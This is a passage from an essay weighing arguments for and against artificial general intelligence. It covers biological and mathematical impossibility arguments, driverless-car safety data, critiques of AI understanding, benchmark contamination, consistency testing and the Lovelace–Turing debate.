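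By 1992 he took neural networks more seriously, but he thought a network would generalise from its experience as people do only if it shared their needs, desires and emotions and had a similar body. Otherwise it might rely on features that no person would consider relevant. Something like this happened to the network that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits, which predicted positions very well without finding the law behind them. But language models have none of these needs, and they now give sensible advice about a great many situations without being given a list of relevant facts. Training strengthens whatever connections help a model predict the next word, so the parts of a text that matter most to what follows come to have the most influence on the output. After training, the colour of the walls has little effect on a model's answer about the bomb, so the model does not have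 to label it irrelevant.

### The biological argument

The dispute has since moved to situations unlike anything in a machine's training. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that only living things can exploit new opportunities. They begin with everyday objects. A screwdriver tightens screws, but it can also open a tin of paint or wedge a door. An engine block can serve as a paperweight or the chassis of a tractor, and someone could crack coconuts on one of its corners. These uses may not be infinite, but nobody can list them in advance, because they depend on what people want and can do, which keeps changing. Nor can anyone deduce one use from another. An engine block makes a good paperweight because it is heavy, but its weight doesn't imply that its corners can crack coconuts.

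They argue that a program can work only with the kinds of objects, properties and relations that its designers have given it, explicitly or implicitly. They compare this to Lego, whose bricks can make an enormous number of things, but only in combinations that the bricks allow. Someone with sticky tape and a cutter can join the pieces in ways that no rule of the system covers. In their view, living things can go beyond a given system in this way, but algorithms cannot.

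Roli and colleagues argue that the difference arises because an algorithm wants nothing. A living cell has to keep producing and repairing its own parts or it dies, so some things are good for it and others bad, even though it has no mind. They use the term "affordances" for the opportunities and obstacles that something with goals meets in its surroundings, and conclude that a program has none except those its designers put in, even if it controls a robot. Suppose a robot has to open a coconut and has only an engine block. It might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp, but it would have no way of knowing that these properties are useful for the task and that being able to push the block to the left is not.

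Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, also argue that no algorithm could do what organisms do. Organisms live in a "large world", where problems are ill-defined, clues are ambiguous and almost anything might matter. Algorithms operate in a "small world", where someone has already defined the problem. To turn a large world into a small one, an agent must decide which features of its surroundings to consider. If it decides by searching through possible sets of features, it needs to know which sets to search. Choosing those sets is another problem of the same kind, which leads to a third, and so on without end.

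Jaeger and colleagues argue that rules of thumb cannot explain how an agent recognizes what is relevant in a new situation. Each rule works only in certain kinds of situation, so the agent must already see which similarities between situations are relevant before it can apply one. They add that relevant things share no property on which a general rule could be based. Since organisms can still recognize what is relevant, they conclude that organisms do not do so by following an algorithm. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) concludes that no improvement in data, hardware or methods of inference will solve the problem within the present approach to engineering AI.

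### Why being alive might not be necessary

Even if organisms can tell what matters because they have to stay alive, something else might be able to do it another way, just as aeroplanes fly without feathers. The biological argument therefore depends on its reasons for thinking that algorithms cannot tell what matters, rather than on its account of how organisms do.

The argument about unlistable uses is weaker than it looks, because finding one good use for an object does not require a list of all its uses, just as speaking does not require a list of all possible sentences. Roli and colleagues also say that to come up with cracking the coconut on the engine block, a program would need the information that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting breakable things against such corners breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable. A language model can learn all this from texts whose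 writers never imagined an engine block and a coconut together. Roli and colleagues would say that the use was then implicit in the model from the start, and so was not a discovery. But a person stranded with the same two objects would also rely on prior knowledge of what sharp corners do to shells, so by that standard the person's idea would not be a discovery either.

Roli and colleagues also apply their argument to mathematics. They compare a mathematician to someone stumbling through dark rooms until each light comes on, and say that the insight itself is not algorithmic. The rapid progress of AI in mathematics that Patel describes is hard to reconcile with this claim, unless machines can reach the same results without insight, in which case the results don't require it.

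The regress that Jaeger and colleagues describe would paralyse organisms too if nothing stopped it. Natural selection stops it in bacteria. A bacterium never has to choose which chemicals to consider, because it inherits its responses from ancestors that survived while others with worse responses died out. Jaeger and colleagues themselves explain bacterial behaviour by trial and error over countless generations. Training can stop the regress in a similar way. A network starts with random responses, and training alters the ones that lead to errors, so the network does not first have to search through every possible set of features.

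They could answer that people decide what counts as an error when a machine is trained, whereas a bacterium's own survival depends on its responses. This difference is real, but it concerns whose goal the system serves, and it is possible to judge what is relevant to someone else's goal. A vet can tell which of a dog's symptoms matter, even though her own life isn't at risk. Perhaps she can do so only because she is a living creature who has been ill herself, but that is a separate claim about what learning to be a vet requires, and it needs its own evidence.

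Roli and colleagues also say that an AI system's inputs wholly determine its outputs, so none of its actions come from the history of its internal organisation. In *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter replies that language models have plenty of such history in the gigabytes of connection strengths they acquire in training. The commenter suspects that the phrase is an obscure way of saying "memory". Roli and colleagues mean more than memory, since an organism's earlier states also built and maintained its later ones. However, it is unclear why a system that repairs itself should be better at seeing what to do with an object such as a coconut.

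Both papers make concessions that matter more to forecasters than their conclusions do. Jaeger and colleagues allow that algorithms can mimic the way organisms find what is relevant, though never capture it completely. Roli and colleagues allow for powerful AI with "quite impressive and general abilities". They also admit that their argument might not matter in practice if nobody could tell a sophisticated algorithm from a true agent by observation. They reply that their theory explains more about living things than its rivals do, but that gives no reason to expect algorithms and true agents to perform differently.

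Roli and colleagues compare the limit they describe to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal theory rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths about numbers unproved. They point out that mathematicians hardly ever run into such truths. If tasks that algorithms cannot do were equally rare, a machine could still do nearly all the cognitive tasks that people do, which is all AGI requires. Roli and colleagues also leave open that engineers might build robots out of living cells, and their argument would not apply to those robots.

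### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

A more ambitious argument relies on mathematics instead of the needs of living things. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue from three premises that AGI is impossible, however fast computers become.

1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
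3. Nobody can build an adequate mathematical model of the behaviour of a complex system.
4. So no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean one that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, and has parts whose interactions change with the context. Weather, economies and brains are examples. They accept that the brain is entirely physical and deny only that people can find the equations that would describe it well enough.

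This conclusion rules out AGI only if AGI would have to reproduce the system that makes people intelligent. They assume this explicitly in their 2022 book, where they write that "the only way" to engineer human-level intelligence is to create a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system.

The third premise rests mainly on the claim that complex systems are non-ergodic. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite with a gamble that they take from the physicist Ole Peters. In every round, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average factor across many players is

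$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1.5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.6 = 1.05$$

so the gamble seems to offer a gain of 5 per cent a round. But one player who keeps playing will win about half the time and lose about half the time. A win and a loss together multiply the player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the typical factor for a single round is

$$\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} = \sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$$

which is a loss of about 5 per cent. Suppose that everyone starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds. The expected average is about $13,150, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses ends up with 52 cents. A few extremely lucky players account for the high average.

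Landgrebe and Smith connect this to the way machines learn. Training looks for a model $f$ that makes the average error on past examples small:

$$\hat{R}_n(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $x_i$ is an input such as a photograph, $y_i$ is the right answer, and $\ell$ measures how far the model's answer is from the right one. A small average error on past examples reliably indicates small errors later only if later cases come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up as often as before. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic and never meets this condition.

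The gamble does not support such a strong conclusion. Learning fails when the odds change, but the coin's odds never do, so a program that had watched enough rounds could learn them and make money. If it staked only a quarter of its wealth each time, a win would multiply the total by 1.125 and a loss by 0.9. One win and one loss together would multiply it by 1.0125, so its wealth would typically grow by about 0.6 per cent a round. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example is much simpler than a real complex system, but it shows that a process can be non-ergodic and still be easy to learn from.

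Some parts of the world change more than others. Last year's share prices are a poor guide to next year's, but hard corners will still break coconuts. Landgrebe and Smith say that when the distribution changes, good results in training provide "no guarantee" of good results later. They are right, but a system may still succeed most of the time without a guarantee. To show that AGI is impossible, they would have to show that machines must fail at a large share of human tasks.

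### Universal approximation and physical simulation

Landgrebe and Smith answer two theoretical objections. One relies on a proof by George Cybenko and others, from around 1989, that a neural network with enough units in a single layer between its input and output can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. The objection is that if intelligent behaviour is a function from what someone perceives to what they do, some network should be able to match it.

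Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem does not establish whether training on a limited number of examples will ever find that network. They add that it concerns a fixed function on a bounded region, while the real world has no fixed bounds and intelligent behaviour may not be a stable function. The first reply is enough to show that the theorem gives no reason to expect AGI. But they concede that networks are not held back by an inability to represent the right behaviour. The remaining issue is how well training works, which the theorem cannot settle.

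The other objection comes from physics and resembles Chalmers's argument about emulating the brain. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. The brain is such a system, so a computer could simulate it and do whatever it does. (Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind, because an ordinary one cannot meet his strict standard for quantum systems.)

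Landgrebe and Smith answer that Deutsch's principle is an unproven conjecture. They add that applying it to a particular brain would require the equations for that brain and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the surroundings that the brain constantly reacts to. They also argue that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one course of events and would not predict what an open environment will do next.

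The second answer is a strong objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but not to the view that a much coarser copy would do. The third is weaker, because a person's life is also a single course of events, and people act sensibly without being able to predict everything around them. If a simulated accountant responded to new tax laws as the real one would, it would not matter that neither had foreseen them.

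Landgrebe and Smith summarise their position by saying that simulating a brain may be possible "in principle", but that the models are unobtainable "in practice". This fits badly with their claim that no machine will ever achieve AGI. A practical obstacle can last a very long time, but showing that it will last for ever requires a further argument.

### Doing what the brain does without copying it

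The computer scientist William Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, rejects the assumption that AGI has to copy the brain. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, argues that the aim is to create something functionally equivalent to the brain, meaning that it gets similar results, whatever goes on inside. Human ability also covers a wide range, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within it. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, which may be right about ladders but overlooks rockets.

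Rapaport also questions whether Landgrebe and Smith have shown that the ladder is impossible. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. He did so by assuming that such a program exists and deriving a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith claim the same mathematical kind of impossibility, but Rapaport finds no such proof in their book. They show at most that no known method can fully model a complex system. They consider whether mathematicians might invent a better method, but reply that it would have to be a greater advance than calculus and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought it would never come. The physicists' pessimism is some evidence that no such method is possible, but it doesn't prove it.

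Engineers usually don't need a full model either. Rapaport points out that nobody can calculate turbulence exactly, yet people build working steam engines. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, notes that the motions of several bodies that attract one another can be chaotic, and that in general no formula gives their exact paths. NASA still hit an asteroid 160 metres across, 7 million miles away, and changed its course. Simon admits that weather and stock markets are harder, and that even NASA cannot forecast the weather a month ahead.

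Simon also asks what Landgrebe and Smith mean when they say that people cope with complex systems. If coping means doing as well as someone with an accurate model of the system would, then people do not cope, as their results from investing in shares show. If it means something more modest, such as getting by, then Landgrebe and Smith have not shown that a machine would need an accurate model to do it.

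In their 2026 paper, they define intelligence, which they think people have and machines lack, as the brain's ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". But a person who meets a new situation has had a lot of preparation. Evolution shaped her brain over hundreds of millions of years, and she has spent decades learning how objects and people behave. When she rents a car abroad and finds the controls in unfamiliar places, she looks for a lever near the wheel because other cars have had one there. If nothing in the past resembled the present, her experience would be useless, just as training data would be to a machine. If enough of the past does carry over for her to learn from, a machine may be able to learn from it too.

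Landgrebe and Smith could still argue that people learn more from their experience than machines do. People usually need far fewer examples than a network does, and they keep learning as they work, while a typical language model's connections stay fixed once its developers release it. These are serious weaknesses of present designs, but the mathematics of ergodicity does not rule out a machine that learns faster or keeps learning.

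The 2026 paper also makes a testable prediction. Landgrebe and Smith dispute the usual evidence from benchmarks, but they expect tests with constantly renewed material to show that machines cannot cope with sequences of words or symbols absent from their training. Taken literally, this prediction is already false, because the network Othello-GPT made almost no illegal moves in games that began with an opening its developers had removed from its training data. However, Othello has fixed rules, so the novelty was mild. A better test would be a setting in which people keep doing unexpected things.

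### Driverless cars

City traffic is such a setting. Pedestrians step out from behind vans, drivers wave each other through, and roadworks appear overnight. Landgrebe and Smith argue in their book that self-driving cars need the certainty of a mathematical proof, and that nobody can attain it for complex systems. Rapaport replies that human drivers do not offer that certainty either. He thinks self-driving cars should be judged by whether the total number of serious accidents falls, even if they have some kinds of accident that human drivers do not.

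Driverless cars now provide a lot of evidence about this. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports an analysis by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. Its cars drove more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance. Waymo has an interest in the result, and the comparison depends on which human drivers count as comparable. But the difference is large, and the mileage equals several hundred human lifetimes of driving.

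This is hard to reconcile with the view that only a being with something at stake can tell what matters. Nothing matters to the car, and it has no model of the city that meets Landgrebe and Smith's standard. It still has to respond to a child at the kerb and ignore a plastic bag in the road, and it does so well enough to injure fewer people than human drivers do.

The same Fortune article describes the kind of failure that the critics would expect. Several Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. A person would normally understand that the officers wanted everyone to stay behind them. Waymo says nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time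 that year.

A low average injury rate can hide mistakes like this, because unusual situations make up a small part of 270 million miles. Such mistakes could matter much more for a hospital manager or a diplomat, who deals with unusual situations much of the time and for whom one misjudgement can outweigh many routine successes. Driving is also a single skill, and Waymo's cars get help with it. They operate only in areas the company has prepared for, and remote staff can provide advice when a car's software cannot determine what to do. After the freeway incidents, it was people who recognised that something had gone wrong and decided to stop the rides.

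Human drivers also get help from instructors, road signs and the police, and still make mistakes that look absurd afterwards. The failure at the closure would be evidence of a permanent limit if Waymo's cars kept making this sort of mistake however much they learned from earlier ones. If they learn to handle closures they have never seen, including ones where an officer improvises, the failure will look more like a gap in their training. As of 18 November 2026, Waymo's cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

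## Whether success without understanding counts as evidence of general intelligence

Waymo's cars perform very well on average but make some mistakes that few human drivers would make. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warned of this combination in AI systems generally. *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (Mitchell 2019), which first appeared in the New York Times in November 2018, argues that systems that do not understand what they are doing will fail in unexpected places. If that is right, the successes of such systems are weak evidence of general intelligence.

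### The barrier of meaning

*On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (Mitchell, 2020) takes its title from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered in 1986 whether AI would ever "crash the barrier of meaning". Mitchell uses the phrase to express the belief that people actually understand the situations they encounter, while even the most advanced machines do not yet understand as people do.

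In 2018, Mitchell gave examples of mistakes by AI programs, most of them small and odd. Her phone's transcription of "the bareheaded man needed a hat" began "the bear headed man". Google Translate translated a pig's pen as *stylo*, the French word for a writing pen. Vision programs that could identify the objects in a living room began to misidentify them after researchers pasted a small elephant into a corner of the picture. Programs that played a video game better than people failed if someone moved the paddle. Mitchell thought that people avoid such mistakes because they know how the world works and can adapt that knowledge to new situations. She was "certain" that forecasts of imminent human-level AI would fall short, including Shane Legg's prediction that it would come in the mid-2020s.

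Her argument combines the claim that these programs lack humanlike understanding with the claim that their success does not carry over to cases unlike their training. Nobody can test the first claim by checking answers, since the man in Searle's room gives perfect answers without understanding. But anyone can test the second by moving the paddle and seeing whether the program still succeeds.

These claims are easy to confuse. Mind Matters' *Machines just don't do meaning*, a commentary on Mitchell's article, attributes the danger of hacking to a "lack of intrinsic consciousness of the meaning of actions". Mitchell's article does not mention consciousness. She worried that a few stickers on a stop sign could make a car read it as a yield sign, and that mistake would be just as dangerous if the car were conscious.

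The claim about new cases can be true of one generation of machines and false of the next. Current chatbots correctly take "pen" to mean an enclosure in Mitchell's sentence about the pig. Mitchell doubted that bigger networks and more data would be enough to overcome the barrier of meaning, but much of the improvement in translation has come from them. Either these systems now understand more, or they need less understanding to translate well than she thought.

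### The case that general intelligence is already here

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models already have general intelligence, which Mitchell was certain machines would not achieve. The four scholars, who come from philosophy, computer science and linguistics, use a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.

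They argue by inference to the best explanation, accepting the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence. Daily Nous quotes their comparison with other people, whose understanding we infer from how they behave, talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads. No single test is conclusive, but evidence accumulates.

According to Johnson's description for the University of California, the article sorts this evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what Turing's test requires. In March 2025 other researchers in San Diego found that judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did actual humans. The second tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary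 scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that general intelligence does not require the third because hardly any people reach it.

The article also answers several objections, including the claim that models are "stochastic parrots" and must therefore fail on truly new problems. Results on Olympiad problems, which are newly written each year, count against this claim, as do recent proofs of previously unproved theorems. In the comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a blog post about the article, one reader argued that models can only interpolate, or fill in between cases they have seen, but that most human work, even in science, is interpolation too.

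Another commenter doubted that the word has a clear sense here. If a case has only two measurements, such as height and weight, a new one will usually fall within the range of the old ones. But suppose that it has 1,000 independent measurements, each with a 1 per cent chance of falling outside the range seen in training. The chance that all of them fall inside is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

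or about 1 in 23,000. Text is more complicated than this, but the same thing happens in any space with a great many dimensions: nearly every new case is outside the old range in some respect. So "models only interpolate" is either false or needs a better definition before it can predict any failure.

Another objection is that language models have no model of the world. Chen and colleagues answer that having one requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different. By this standard, a system that can say whether an umbrella would be worth taking if the wind dropped has some model of umbrellas and wind. A commenter at Daily Nous objects that this ignores Searle's Chinese room, where a man could answer such questions without understanding them. That objection is fair if a world model requires understanding. If it only has to support good answers, the requirement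 is still demanding, since the network that learned the paths of planets without Newton's law would have failed questions about forces.

Chen and colleagues reply to critics who say that language models lack agency. They argue that the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a source of accurate answers that never acts unasked, would still be intelligent. They make a similar argument about lacking a body, since people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. Daniel Story replies in the same discussion that the argument about bodies conflicts with their own definition. People use their brains to control their bodies, so a system that cannot control a body may be unable to do "almost all" human cognitive tasks, however intelligent it is.

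Story's objection shows how much the answer depends on the standard used for general intelligence. Chen and colleagues compare the models with individual people, none of whom has mastered every field. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel asked when a system would outperform a strong professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which nobody alive could do. Chen and colleagues could therefore be right that general intelligence has arrived, while the panel is right that such a system may be decades away. *Turing cycles* (2026), another response, criticizes the article for moving from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they were the same. The claim that AGI is already here is ambiguous unless it comes with a stated standard.

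### Whether it matters how a machine was made

Some critics think the comparison with other people is unfair because we know how the machines were built. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as black boxes and judge both by their outputs. Vannacci argues that only the human mind is a black box. Nobody fully knows how it produces intelligent behaviour, but engineers built language models and know that they work by statistical prediction of the next token. Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain the models' behaviour without appealing to understanding. Vannacci accepts that AGI is possible, but says that establishing it would require behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain.

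No physical system could meet that standard once people knew enough about it. If neuroscientists eventually explain everything a person says by the firing of neurons, that will not mean the person was never intelligent. One explanation can also be true without making another redundant. The movement of electrons fully explains why a chess program makes a move, but it is still true that the program moved its queen because a knight was attacking it.

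Next-token prediction also explains less than Vannacci suggests. GPT-2 and GPT-3 both predicted the next token, but only GPT-3 could add, so next-token prediction alone cannot explain the difference. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, admits in Johnson's report that "we do not understand why we were successful".

Maudlin's objection is better. Besides the lookup table, he used the example of apples. Shoppers can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but a glance would not be enough if they learned that people had put a lot of work into making things that look like apples. Similarly, Maudlin argues, we credit other people with intelligence because we think they produce their behaviour in much the way we do. A computer's history gives us reason to doubt that it does, so the same behaviour is weaker evidence of intelligence in a computer. He would more readily credit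 a silicon alien with intelligence, since it would presumably have evolved.

This is an undercutting defeater in Pollock's sense, and Maudlin is right that information about a thing's origin can supply one. What it undercuts depends on the conclusion. Learning that an apple was molded from wax is a reason to doubt both that it grew on a tree and that it will taste good. If chemists instead assembled the apple molecule by molecule, its origin is a reason to doubt only that it grew, since it would taste like any other. Most forecasters are interested in what a system can do, which corresponds to how the apple tastes. For them, the fact that engineers built the system matters if it gives a specific reason to expect failures that a person with the same results would not have.

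### Good answers without the ability behind them

In *Jagged Intelligence*, a more recent essay in The Yale Review, Mitchell describes a network that was very accurate at distinguishing malignant skin lesions from harmless ones. It was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because doctors had often placed rulers beside the malignant ones. Mitchell also points out that tests designed for people rest on assumptions about people, for example that nobody taking the bar exam has memorised thousands of books.

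Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, make this point precise. An exam can ask only a few of the possible questions about a concept. It works for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, when the middle line should have seven, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call a smallest set of questions that exposes every human misunderstanding a keystone. In symbols, $S$ is a keystone if

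$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

where $f$ is a way of interpreting the concept, $f^*$ is the correct way, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of all the ways in which people interpret it. A language model's interpretation may not belong to $\mathcal{F}_h$. The model could then answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

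The paper tested how often models fail to use concepts they can define. It asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, then apply them. The definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, the models still failed 40 per cent of the time to produce an example that met given conditions, and 40 per cent of the time to edit one as instructed. They misjudged whether something was an example about 27 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent error rate expected from guessing. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not.

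Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a person who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes, but they rely on examples and did not test people on the same tasks. Many students can recite a definition and then misapply it, so the human rate is probably not zero. The models all date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems. Consistency also varied widely among these models. In a related experiment, models produced an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept and later had to say which it was. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03. Regardless of these numbers, a high score on a human exam is good evidence about a machine only if the machine's misunderstandings resemble ours.

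A machine can also do well because it has seen the answers, a problem researchers call contamination. Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. Contamination also affected SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks that developers used most. In it, a model has to repair 500 real faults in open-source software without seeing the tests used to check each repair. Leading systems were scoring around 80 per cent when OpenAI, which had created this version of the benchmark, withdrew its support in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

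The company's engineers had examined 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. According to Landgrebe and Smith, 82 of the problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions, and some of the tests rejected repairs that worked. The audit also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

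Memorised solutions inflate a model's score, while tests that reject working repairs lower it. At least 82 of the 500 problems were flawed, so an excellent programmer who had never seen the answers might have scored below 90 per cent. A machine that scored much higher might have done so partly because it had memorised the answers that unfair tests accepted.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on it at release, while comparable models scored over 70 per cent on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith call the contrast "striking", though they grant that the new tasks were also harder. OpenAI later reported that the best result on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Because those tasks are also public, contamination may again explain some of the rise, and OpenAI has since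 audited this test too. But anyone who took the original 23 per cent as the models' true level, free of memorised answers, would have badly underestimated what models could soon do.

Landgrebe and Smith, two of the firmest opponents of AGI, think that the audits substantially weaken the empirical case for general intelligence. But they say that a faulty test cannot show that an ability is absent, and that it would be a mistake to count these faults as support for their own claim that AGI is impossible. They therefore accept that the audits undercut the case for general intelligence without rebutting it.

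### Easy questions, sixteen times over

Asking new questions that are easy for people, and asking them repeatedly, avoids some of these problems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 such questions in 136 groups of four. The questions in a group require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, gave each question to 18 models six times.

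The best five models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers in a row. The estimate averaged 85.8 per cent for the same five models, ranging from 80.5 for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. For Claude Opus 5.5, which got 91.2 per cent on a single try, it was 63 per cent.

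Some drop is inevitable, because small error rates add up. If a model's mistakes were independent of one another, its chance of 16 right answers in a row would be its single-try rate multiplied by itself 16 times. For Astra, which got 97.8 per cent on a single try, that would be

$$0.978^{16} \approx 0.70$$

Astra actually scored 92.4 per cent, so its mistakes must be concentrated on a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. These questions do not seem to share a skill that it lacks, because across the best 12 models, failing one question in a group only weakly predicted failing the others. When one of these models made mistakes in a group, it usually made them on only one question and got the other three right on all six tries. This is a problem for users, who cannot easily learn from one failure what to avoid next.

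The failures are less clearly related to meaning. About 73 per cent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting overlapping objects or misjudging which way an arrow points. A person can miscount objects and still understand what they are. More time to reason helped very little with these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its consistency score rose by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only 3 on vision.

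Parroting would produce a different mistake, in which a model gives the textbook answer to a well-known riddle that someone has changed. Kelly and colleagues did find such mistakes, but these and the acceptance of false premises together made up 8 per cent of the wrong answers, or less than 1 per cent of all the answers from the 18 models. Kelly and colleagues had also chosen questions that models were likely to fail, since they kept only those that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong.

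People also made mistakes. Four people tried the original question in each group with only pen and paper, and 90.8 per cent of their answers were right, even after Kelly and colleagues discarded every question that fewer than three of the four could solve. Nobody tested whether people could get 16 right in a row. People did best on vision and worst on logic, while the reverse was true of the models. So the exam shows that models fail on different kinds of questions from people, as Mitchell predicted, but it doesn't show that the best models fail more often.

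### What a forecaster should do about it

A forecaster who finds test scores unreliable can look for evidence that depends less on tests, such as performance on real research work. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing code that serves models to users.

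The agents could not have memorised the answers to this work, but researchers presumably hand over the tasks that they think an agent can manage, so the agents might do worse on a random selection. Researchers may also miss mistakes in work that looks finished. The figures are still useful evidence that a model can score 80 per cent on a coding test without being able to do 80 per cent of a programmer's job.

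Such doubts can delay a forecast by eight months in a simple calculation. A forecaster might extend OpenAI's trend using the odds of success (successes divided by failures). The odds were 23 to 77 in March, or about 0.30, and 46 to 54 in October, or about 0.85, so they multiplied by about 2.85 in seven months. If that continued, the agents would reach 90 per cent, which is odds of 9, about 16 months later, in February 2028. If a critic then persuaded the forecaster that a third of the reported successes contained serious unnoticed mistakes, the rates would fall to about 15 and 31 per cent, and the date would move to October 2028.

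Two measurements are far too few for a serious forecast, but the example shows that an objection can weaken a forecast without refuting it. Throwing out a third of the successes moves the date by eight months, because the critic's objection applies equally to March and October and leaves most of the growth intact. Doubts about the growth itself matter more. If developers had spent those months training their agents on the tasks that OpenAI counts, for example, the rise might not be evidence of progress on other work.

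The need for consistency is a better reason to expect delay. Kelly and colleagues cite research finding that AI agents' consistency improved more slowly than their average accuracy. Forecasts that extrapolate from average accuracy may therefore be too early for work where one mistake in a hundred is too many, such as prescribing drugs, but about right for work that someone checks anyway. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that language models are very effective in software engineering if people carefully review the output.

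A critic would need a reason to think success will level off well short of what the forecast requires. The gap between 79 and 25 per cent could be an early sign of this. Suppose half of all research tasks were like monitoring and half were like writing code to serve models. If the agents became perfect at monitoring but stayed at 25 per cent on the code, their average would stop at 62.5 per cent, however fast it had been rising before.

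The agents did far better at monitoring training runs than at coding, which does not fit the usual arguments about meaning very well. Monitoring a run requires noticing which of many changing numbers matter, and machines are supposed to be bad at that if nothing matters to them. Code should suit them better, since it is made of formal symbols and can be tested by running it. Perhaps the gap arises because most monitoring is routine, while the code has to fit a large system that no agent knows well. A critic who thinks that a lack of understanding will hold machines back could make the claim testable by naming the kinds of work they will still mostly fail at in two years.

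## Whether machines that learn from people can go beyond human knowledge

A superintelligence would have to discover things that nobody knows, and a critic might say that machines can't do this. Ada Lovelace raised a doubt of this kind in her 1843 notes on Babbage's Analytical Engine, about a century before anyone built an electronic computer. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

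Alan Turing answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He agreed that she had no evidence that the Engine could originate anything, but thought this left open what other machines might do. He also considered a version of her objection, that machines never surprise us, and replied that they often surprised him, usually because he had not bothered to calculate what they would do. He thought this version assumed that someone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it, a mistake he considered philosophers and mathematicians especially prone to. He also proposed that a teacher could train a machine like a child, while having little idea of what was going on inside it.

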